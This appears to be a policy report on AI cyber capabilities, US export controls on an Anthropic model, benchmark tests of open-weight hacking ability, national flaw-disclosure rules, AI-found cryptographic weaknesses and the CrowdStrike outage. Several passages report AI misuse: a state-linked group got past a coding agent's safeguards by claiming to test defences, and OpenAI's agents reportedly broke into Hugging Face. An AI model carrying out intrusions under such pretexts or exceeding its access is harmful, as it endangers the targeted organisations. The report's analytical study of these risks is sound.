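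Customers of Fable 5 never receive its weights. They send requests to Anthropic's computers, which return answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, because no technology passes to the user. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

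Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the order might have controlled. The weights are the best legal fit, but a rule about weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could arguably count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would also depend on the claim that Anthropic's filters are too weak to block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

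The government's best argument for treating use of a model as an export is distillation, because a rival who collects enough of the model's answers to train another model on them acquires part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a precedent from ordinary software that complicates this argument. Experts can slowly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the law does not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

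The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security explains that the department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China. This one cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, which the department had never used before. It also cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for that step. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

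### Why defenders want these models

Finding a flaw in a program means reading the code, guessing where it will mishandle unexpected input, and testing the guess. AI models can do this continuously on many programs at once. Defenders use the discovery to repair the flaw and attackers use it to break in, so it matters greatly who finds it first. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding flaws, discovered a critical one in the SQLite database software that only attackers had known about. The developers repaired it before anyone could use it. Anthropic reported that a preview of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

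Project Glasswing is meant to give defenders that head start. A partner such as Microsoft can search its own products for flaws and fix them before equally capable models reach the public. It has to report flaws in other people's software through systems whose rules differ between countries.

Cyberattacks are also becoming cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2026, that used a realistic simulation of an attack on a company. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, a doubling about every seven months. A full attempt cost about £65, so an attacker with £10,000 could make about 150 attempts.

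No public model in those tests finished the attack, and the attempts were noisy and fairly easy to detect. But by July, four publicly released closed models had completed a different simulated attack.

### How close an open-weight model comes

An attacker who cannot use American models can download a Chinese one. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

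They first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into an attack. It has to crash the program, then read and change its memory, and finally run code of its own choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall. The previous strongest open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 24%.

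The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into a full takeover, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
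| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 |

The gap is wide for the hardest work, which is turning a flaw in well-defended software into a takeover. It is narrower for moving through a badly defended network, where an attacker can tolerate a low success rate. An attacker who tried 100 networks like this one, with a one in ten chance of success on each, would expect to get through about ten.

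That rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was built with a route through it. The testers also ran only a few of their usual benchmark evaluations on Kimi K3.

The table probably overstates the gap that attackers face in practice. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks, and users can remove them once its weights are public.

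### What defenders lose when attackers are not cut off

Citing these developments, Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey warn that a country can lose the best defensive tools while its attackers keep nearly as good ones. Frontier models make attacks cheaper, and defenders can offset this by using equally good models. But only the US and China produce such models, and either country can withdraw them from everyone else within days. Attackers are harder to cut off because they can download open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts with American companies.

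The part about attackers has a real case behind it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The group claimed to be testing defences, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The evidence comes from Anthropic alone.

The events of June give less support to the claim about defenders. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter saying that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", IAPP reports. That was true for Project Glasswing's partners, who lost Mythos 5, but much less true for Fable 5 users, because that model's classifiers already blocked a lot of security work. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available, and Anthropic's tests found that both could identify the flaws in Amazon's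 report. Anthropic used this evidence to defend Fable 5, but it also implies that most defenders lost little when the model disappeared.

Mozilla estimates a lag of four months, which gives defenders with access to a new closed model roughly 120 days before attackers can download something similar. The 18-day cut-off took away 15% of that head start, and a four-month ban would have taken away all of it. The head start may also be getting shorter. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the gap in hacking ability shrank during 2026. If the lag fell to two months, the same 18 days would be 30% of the head start.

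Most attackers do not need a frontier model. The AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this and recommend that poorer countries spend on basic security before training models. They also suggest that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A hospital with a year's backlog of flaws to fix would gain little from a better tool for finding more.

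Unrestricted access would also help attackers. If Mythos 5 were as open as Kimi K3, they would gain a model that can turn many difficult flaws into takeovers, which the tested open models cannot do. Restricted early access is a sensible compromise, but it matters which organisations are included. In June the US government made part of that decision, and it readmitted American organisations first.

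Exclusion hurts some foreign organisations more than others. If Microsoft uses Mythos 5 to repair Windows, a water company in Portugal gets the same update as one in Ohio. The Portuguese company is worse off when it relies on software that no Glasswing partner maintains, such as a national billing system or controls written by a local contractor. Small organisations in the US have a similar problem, since few of them are partners either.

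Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model stored at home with enough chips to run it. This protection is fairly cheap, at an estimated tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a country. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, while the smallest planned European gigafactory would start with the equivalent of 25,000. Open-weight models have already helped in one emergency. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face, an AI platform, used them to fight off OpenAI's agents when they broke into it in July 2026.

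### How customers and governments responded

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their daily work had to stop mid-task, usually with no claim under their contracts. Buying the model through a large cloud platform did not help, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The order strengthened the case for European spending on AI.

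Competitors used the order to promote their own models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model without "the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) counts these releases as responses to the order. The marketing certainly was, but GLM-5.2 came out too soon after the order to have been trained in response to it. The paper also notes that Chinese open models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. That share had been growing since late 2024, so the order cannot explain most of it.

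In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis warns against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The order's terms support that warning, since it treated Britons and Russians alike, and American customers lost access too. But a European hospital loses the service whatever the motive, and an accidental cut-off is no easier to plan for than a deliberate one.

The US government had a milder option. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing. Under the order, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before trusted partners receive it. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order rules out compulsory licensing.

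It soon became hard to tell voluntary cooperation from compulsion. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Washington still has no standard way of judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. A narrower order was possible, since the department could have granted the 26 June exemption from the start.

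The next dispute was over the Chinese open-weight models that defenders could fall back on. In July, as Washington debated restricting them, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign, and they were urging the opposite on officials that week. Washington eventually rejected a ban, which would have put American and perhaps allied defenders in the position Woodward and Rogoyski describe, while attackers ignored it.

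In November the Commerce Department again extended its controls to remote access, this time to rented chips. The new rule departs from the department's earlier advice that providing computing capacity is not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It requires a licence when somebody uses rented chips to train or supply models for customers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

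The November rule is much easier to plan around than the June letter because the department published it, named the countries concerned, set a numerical threshold and gave existing providers 90 days to obtain a licence. But Morrison Foerster reports that it also introduced licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, yet its companies now need US permission to buy the chips.

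## Separate national systems for reporting software flaws

Anyone who finds a software flaw, including a Project Glasswing partner using Mythos, has to decide whom to tell and how soon, and the rules now differ among the United States, Europe and China. All three use much of the same software, so a warning that doesn't reach one of them leaves people there open to attack.

### From discovery to repair

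Whoever finds a flaw, whether a lone researcher, a security company or an AI agent, normally tells the software's maker in private. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch to fix it. An authorised organisation, often the maker itself, gives the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999 with US government money. The maker then publishes the patch for users to install, and the catalogue entry appears at about the same time.

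This custom of staying silent until a patch exists is called coordinated disclosure. Many finders give the maker 90 days and then publish even if there is no patch, which discourages makers from ignoring them. Releasing a patch also starts a race between attackers and users who need to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the patch repaired.

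A single numbering system saves time during that race. The flaw found in the Log4j software in 2021 is CVE-2021-44228 everywhere. A hospital's scanning tool, its suppliers' bulletins and a government alert can all use that number, so staff know they refer to the same problem. With separate catalogues, somebody has to match the entries. Matching every pair of catalogues takes one table for two catalogues and ten for five. If a match is missing, a vulnerable machine can look safe.

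### Counting the days of exposure

A simple measure of exposure is the number of days between the first party learning of a flaw and the last affected user being able to fix it:

exposure = (day the last user can install a fix) − (day the first party knows)

Suppose computers in blocs A and B run the same program, and each bloc has its own manufacturers who build it into their products. A researcher in A finds a flaw on day 0, and manufacturers in each bloc need 20 days to produce a patch. If they all learn of the flaw that day, users in both blocs can fix it on day 20. If B's manufacturers learn 30 days later, B's users have to wait until day 50.

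The extra 30 days are much more dangerous than the first 20 because A's patch has already revealed the flaw. Assume attackers break into one computer per million each day while the flaw is secret, and 100 per million each day once a patch is public.

| | Both blocs learn on day 0 | B learns on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20 days | 50 days |
| Break-ins in A | 20 | 20 |
| Break-ins in B | 20 | 3,020 |

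The exposure lasts two and a half times as long, but there are 76 times as many break-ins, and all the additional ones are in B. The attack rates in this example are invented. Real rates vary enormously between flaws, but they usually rise sharply after publication.

### The catalogue's funding scare

The shared catalogue came close to losing its funding in 2025. On 15 April MITRE warned the CVE board in a letter that its US government contract would expire the next day. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency that pays for the programme, then extended the contract by 11 months. The catalogue kept running throughout, including after the new expiry date in March 2026.

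The scare showed other countries that the CVE programme they relied on depended on one government contract. Several members of the CVE board announced a CVE Foundation, which would end a single government's control of the programme. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre started GCVE, which lets organisations issue their own numbers without asking a central authority.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. A 2022 EU law had already required it, so it was not a response to the CVE funding scare, although the timing helped its publicity. The database gives each flaw a European number and lists the CVE number beside it. ENISA also issues CVE numbers. So far the database is a cheap backup for the shared catalogue, but it would become a costly rival if the two stopped listing each other's numbers.

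Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. More than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft in 2023, arguing that governments would end up with a list of unrepaired flaws that intelligence agencies could misuse and hackers could steal.

### China's 48-hour rule and the Log4j penalty

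China's rule is broader. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. The rule encourages, but does not require, independent finders to report to the ministry. It also restricts publication before a patch exists and forbids anyone from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

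Under that exception, a Chinese researcher can still tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but cannot warn a Japanese company whose product contains the same mistake. Such a warning would prevent break-ins and take almost no effort.

The reports that companies send to the ministry also reach organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, according to a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. The evidence for this link is circumstantial, since no outsider has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

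The rule was less than three months old when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a flaw in Log4j, a free program that records events and is part of a huge number of other programs. An attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. On 24 November 2021 Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache had released a first patch by the next day.

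The Chinese ministry said it had learned of the flaw on 9 December from another organisation. Later that month it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its system for sharing cyber threat information, because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. If the ministry had heard within two days, it would have known 13 days before the public.

Alibaba Cloud had followed the practice of coordinated disclosure, and the two-day reporting duty did not clearly apply to it because it did not make Log4j. The penalty was mild, but it gave other Chinese companies a reason to tell the ministry first. This need not delay reports to foreign makers, since a company can send both reports on the same day, but a state with its own hackers may then have the details before any patch exists.

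### Early warnings and bans on security software

Since 2008, Microsoft has given selected security companies advance details of flaws in its software, so that their products can block attacks on the day a patch appears. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from the programme for disclosing confidential material about a flaw in Windows.

In July 2025 attackers broke into about 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. According to a researcher at the security firm Trend Micro, Microsoft had first warned its partners about the flaws on 24 June. Attacks began on 7 July, a day before the first patch. Microsoft investigated whether the warning had leaked but did not publicly establish that it had. The timing would also fit attackers finding the flaws themselves, since a researcher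 had demonstrated an attack at a hacking contest in May.

Microsoft then stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to their governments. Those companies now get a general written description at the same time as the patch. The change makes a leak less likely, but it leaves Chinese offices that run Windows somewhat less protected, because their security suppliers now start work on the same day that attackers can start studying the patch.

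Governments are also removing each other's security software. The US banned new sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's products in 2024 and cut off their updates that September. In January 2026 Reuters, citing people briefed on the instruction, reported that Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Beijing reportedly feared that the software could send confidential information abroad. Several of the firms said they sold little or nothing in China.

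The fear is reasonable, because security software can read almost everything on a computer. But a security company with customers in many countries can also see an attack in one and block it in the others within hours, and its researchers report the flaws they find to the software's makers. In 2023, Kaspersky told Apple about four previously unknown flaws in iPhone software after discovering them on its own employees' phones. A ban removes both the spying risk and these warnings, though it may also leave the country with more varied software.

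### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had led each of them to discover that certain cryptographic methods in use across the internet are weaker than people had thought. The problem lies in the mathematics of the methods, so it has always existed, and users have to switch to different cryptography because no software update can repair it. The companies told the US government first, consulted it on what to reveal, and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery.

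The discussions had been going on since summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) points out that the companies appear to be continuing at least some of the research, since their statement defends it by arguing that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway.

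The NSA and two other US agencies issued the first public warning on 2 December, saying that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods, which the US standards body NIST published in 2024, use different mathematics from the weakened ones and should resist future quantum computers.

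Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance lists several older cryptographic methods to find and remove but doesn't describe any of them as broken. As a stopgap, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

Other organisations learned different amounts:

- **Britain.** The National Cyber Security Centre heard from the US through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Its technology chief called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms.
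- **Germany.** The federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, based its own call for a faster switch on publications by AI companies and US agencies, as Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026) reports. If it had a classified briefing too, it did not mention one.
- **American technology companies.** Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle had reportedly received briefings and wanted more detail, according to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026). All six joined OpenAI and Anthropic in backing the NSA's advice. "Yes, we were briefed on something," Cloudflare's chief executive wrote, as quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.
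- **China.** There is no public sign that anybody briefed the Chinese government or Chinese companies.

Anthropic had been far more open earlier in the year. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication put nobody at risk. On 30 November the company also published a theoretical quantum attack, unrelated to the secret findings, on the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Anthropic seems to have become more secretive as the affected systems became more important. Coordinated disclosure would recommend this, but the finder of a flaw would normally tell the maker of the affected system, and Anthropic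 told a government instead.

The exposure in this case lasts years. The table shows the time from summer 2026, when the private discussions were already under way, to each group's target date for finishing the switch.

| Group | Target | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027 | Up to a year |
| Cloudflare | 2027 | Up to a year and a half |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | About four and a half years |
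| Most important US government systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for signatures | Four to five and a half years |
| Other US agencies and British organisations | 2035 | About nine years |

Most of these deadlines were a response to quantum computers, and only the companies have moved theirs earlier because of AI. The table also understates the exposure of long-lived secrets. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they are able to, so a diplomatic message sent in 2026 stays at risk even if the embassy switches to post-quantum encryption in 2027. Britain's cyber agency estimates that 70% of the country's internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption.

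### What it means for countries with their own standards

China and Russia have national encryption standards, partly to avoid trusting American ones. China's SM2 and Russia's GOST signature standard both use elliptic curves, as do most secure websites. The security of elliptic curves depends on a calculation that is easy to perform but very hard to reverse. SM2 uses the same general method as the American standard, with different constants.

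Whether the new findings affect SM2 therefore depends on a detail that the companies are keeping secret. A weakness in one American curve might leave the Chinese curve untouched, while a general shortcut for elliptic curves would weaken both. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reports cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's speculation that 256-bit curves are the weak point, because the NSA's guidance concentrates on one of them while accepting a larger curve and RSA for the transition. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, played this down and said that elliptic curves remain reliable. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, was asked what was affected and replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography," as quoted by Gongora in *Digital security*.

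A Chinese bank has less information to act on than a British one, but it knows the remedy because NIST's post-quantum standards are public. Any country can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. Countries that use American standards can follow the NSA's advice if they trust it. Some have reason to hesitate, since NIST withdrew a random-number generator in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

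China wants its own replacement, which will take longer. It opened a worldwide call for new algorithms in February 2025 and had 119 candidates under public review by September 2026, according to ITHome's *央视谈 AI 破解“抗量子密码*, a summary of a report on Chinese state television. State television told viewers that current systems were safe, but presented Anthropic's published attack as evidence that the main American standards rest on a weak foundation. It also promoted a design from Tsinghua University that avoids the algebraic structure Anthropic attacked. The criticism has some basis, since Anthropic said its result lowered long-term confidence in that structure. But designers use the structure because it makes encryption more efficient, so a Chinese standard without it would probably be slower or need larger keys.

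If China waits for its own standard, its users stay on older cryptography for longer. If it adopts the American standard in the meantime, it has to pay for two migrations. The separate standard could still help everyone if somebody eventually breaks the structured American designs, provided that China publishes it and other countries trust it.

Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* argues that if a handful of foreign models find the flaws, the timing of a country's defence is "effectively set elsewhere". Chinese firms have trouble accessing the leading foreign models, and security questions can lead to identity checks or suspended accounts. The article makes a case for Chinese models, but the problem it describes would apply equally to Brazil or India.

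### When AI finds flaws in bulk

The reporting systems were built when a skilled person needed weeks to find a serious flaw. The CVE catalogue gained about 40,000 entries in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025, and FIRST, an association of emergency response teams, forecast about 59,000 for 2026. Mozilla fixed 22 Firefox flaws that an Anthropic model had found in two weeks early in 2026. A later release that spring included fixes for 271 flaws found with a preview of Mythos.

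Large numbers of false reports are also a problem. The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because they were receiving so many false ones written by AI. NIST used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to almost every CVE entry. In April it began prioritizing flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws in important software, which leaves many other entries incomplete.

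China's candidate algorithms received the same treatment. Researchers posted 104 public findings within three days of the start of the review (Ivezic, *NGCC Round 1*, 2026). An AI-assisted search found programming errors on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second. Researchers in Finland and China separately reported on 30 November that they had used Chinese AI models to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount*, 2026). Openness worked well here because nobody depended on the designs yet. Publishing a flaw helped the designers and endangered no one, and China got foreign experts' work for free.

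Software already in use is harder to handle this way, because repairs take time. The number of known but unrepaired flaws equals the rate of new reports multiplied by the average repair time. A maker that receives 10 reports a month and takes three months to repair each flaw has about 30 open flaws at any time. If AI raises the rate to 100 a month and repairs take just as long, it has about 300. Under a 48-hour rule, the government holds a nearly complete list of them, so as AI improves, the list becomes more valuable to the state's hackers and to anyone who steals it.

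The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that the hacking abilities of models such as Fable 5 would become broadly available within the year, CyberScoop reported.

### The case for telling fewer people

A warning helps defenders only while attackers don't have it, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. In the earlier example, suppose bloc A tells bloc B on day 0, and there is a 10% chance that the warning reaches attackers on day 5. A leak would leave both blocs open to heavy attack for 15 days, with about 1,500 break-ins in each. The expected number of break-ins rises from 20 to about 170 in A and falls from 3,020 to about 170 in B. Sharing prevents far more break-ins than it causes, but because the increase is in A, a government that answers only to voters there may well withhold the warning.

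If B's government also collects flaws for its own hackers, a leak is almost inevitable. Microsoft made its change for this reason, and the reasoning is sound, though limited. Microsoft kept the patch in its warning, which is the part defenders need most, and delayed the part most useful to attackers.

American agencies have also kept flaws secret. The NSA reportedly used one in Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's attack code and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. In May the WannaCry attack used that code to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Most of the victims had not installed the patch, so the NSA's silence was not the only cause, but telling Microsoft earlier would have given them years longer to install it.

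Hoarding flaws made more sense when others were less likely to find the same ones. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 unknown flaws and estimated that outsiders discover roughly 6% of such a collection within a year. AI probably raises that share. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other, though they have not said whether they were the same ones.

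Secrecy about the December findings is easier to justify than secrecy about an ordinary flaw. Replacing encryption takes years, so publishing the method would help attackers long before most users could switch, and the NSA was able to recommend switching without revealing the method. But if other laboratories are months behind, as the record of Chinese models suggests, the secret will probably last for only a small part of the time until 2035. Its value depends on how many systems switch before others find the same mathematics, and a country that learns of the danger late, or does not believe the warning, will have switched fewer of them.

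## The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the case for variety

When many organisations use the same software, a single fault can disrupt all of them. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company based in Texas, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals lost access to some of their systems. Most of China was unaffected because few Chinese organisations use CrowdStrike, so in this case a divided market limited the damage.

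### How one update crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can monitor what every other program does. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules in small files. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added a new type of rule in February 2024 to catch attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The new type had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every rule of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read that field.

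On 19 July a new rule required a particular value in that field. When Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value, it read memory outside its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the rule because it, too, expected 21 values. The company had not run the rule on a test machine, and it sent the file to all customers at once instead of in stages.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days later about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

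The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike had about 18% of the market for modern software that protects individual computers, according to IDC figures in The Edge Singapore, so it was not a monopoly. The damage was large because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that other people depend on.

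Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and six airlines about $860 million, while the 130 manufacturers lost only $36 million. Insurance probably covered 10 to 20% of the total. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, and it modelled these losses instead of collecting them from company accounts. For example, it counted all six airlines as affected, although Southwest kept flying largely as normal.

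The worldwide cost was certainly higher than $5.4 billion. The estimate in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) excludes smaller and foreign companies, losses at companies that relied on the ones that failed, and harm to patients. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals. More than half of those services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the study does not show how many patients the outage affected.

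### Why China largely escaped

China was largely unaffected by the outage, despite its heavy use of Windows, because Chinese companies typically buy security software from domestic firms such as Tencent and 360. About 87% of the personal computers shipped in mainland China in 2023 ran Windows, compared with 79% in the rest of the world, according to NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024). Feng, in *CrowdStrike-Microsoft outage*, cites a count of "tens of thousands" of affected installations in China, or at most about 1% of the world total, mostly at the offices of foreign companies. The count comes from QAX, a Chinese security firm that used the outage to urge organisations to buy domestic products.

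BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* quotes an expert who also credits the local company that runs Microsoft's cloud in China. The company's role probably mattered little, since the fault was in CrowdStrike's file, not Microsoft's cloud.

Government policy partly explains why China avoided the outage, because Beijing has promoted domestic security software since 2018. But Indonesia avoided it too, without such a policy. Only a few thousand computers there used CrowdStrike, according to kucera.news' *China got through the CrowdStrike meltdown virtually unscathed. Here's why* (2024), a repost of an Australian ABC News article. The market leaders in Indonesia were Symantec, an American brand, and Kaspersky, a Russian one, and many organisations in the region found CrowdStrike too expensive. Among CrowdStrike's customers, computers running Linux or macOS kept working, according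 to the company's *Technical Details*.

China was also lucky in whose software failed. A similar mistake by 360 would have crashed computers across China and left American airlines flying.

### The monoculture argument of 2003

A single disease can kill a whole field of genetically identical potatoes. In September 2003 *CyberInsecurity*, a paper by Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists, applied this idea to computers. Nearly all personal computers ran Windows, so a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could use one flaw to infect almost all of them. The Blaster worm had spread this way a month earlier. The paper also argued that Microsoft made the problem worse by tying its products together, which added complexity and made it harder for customers to leave.

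The specialists proposed that no operating system should run more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. The trade association that published their paper had a commercial interest in the argument, since it represented some of Microsoft's rivals. Geer's employer, a security firm that worked for Microsoft, parted with him the week the paper came out.

Microsoft and other critics raised several objections to variety. Two systems need two sets of skills, updates and tests, so a team that splits its time may run both badly. A handful of alternatives may also be too few, because an attacker who can break one system can learn to break three. And a small market share does not by itself protect a product. In March 2004 the Witty worm infected about 12,000 computers in roughly 45 minutes through a flaw in one company's security products.

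The CrowdStrike outage supports the 2003 argument but weakens the case for its remedy, a 50% limit on market share. The outage showed that an honest mistake can cause the kind of damage the specialists feared from a worm, and that software meant to protect computers can be the common weakness. The limit would not have prevented it, because CrowdStrike's overall share was far below 50%. But its customers were concentrated in a few industries, and more than half of the largest American companies used it.

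### The arithmetic of one system and two

Suppose everybody uses one system, which has a 10% chance each year of a serious flaw that cuts off all its users. Now suppose half the users move to a second, independent system with the same 10% chance. The chance that both fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance that exactly one fails is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The table also shows what happens if the two systems are worse or fail together more often.

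| Arrangement | Nobody cut off | Half cut off | Everybody cut off | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system, 10% flaw rate | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Two independent systems, 10% each | 81% | 18% | 1% | 10% |
| Two independent systems, 15% each | 72.25% | 25.5% | 2.25% | 15% |
| Two systems, 15% each, correlation 0.5 | 78.6% | 12.75% | 8.6% | 15% |

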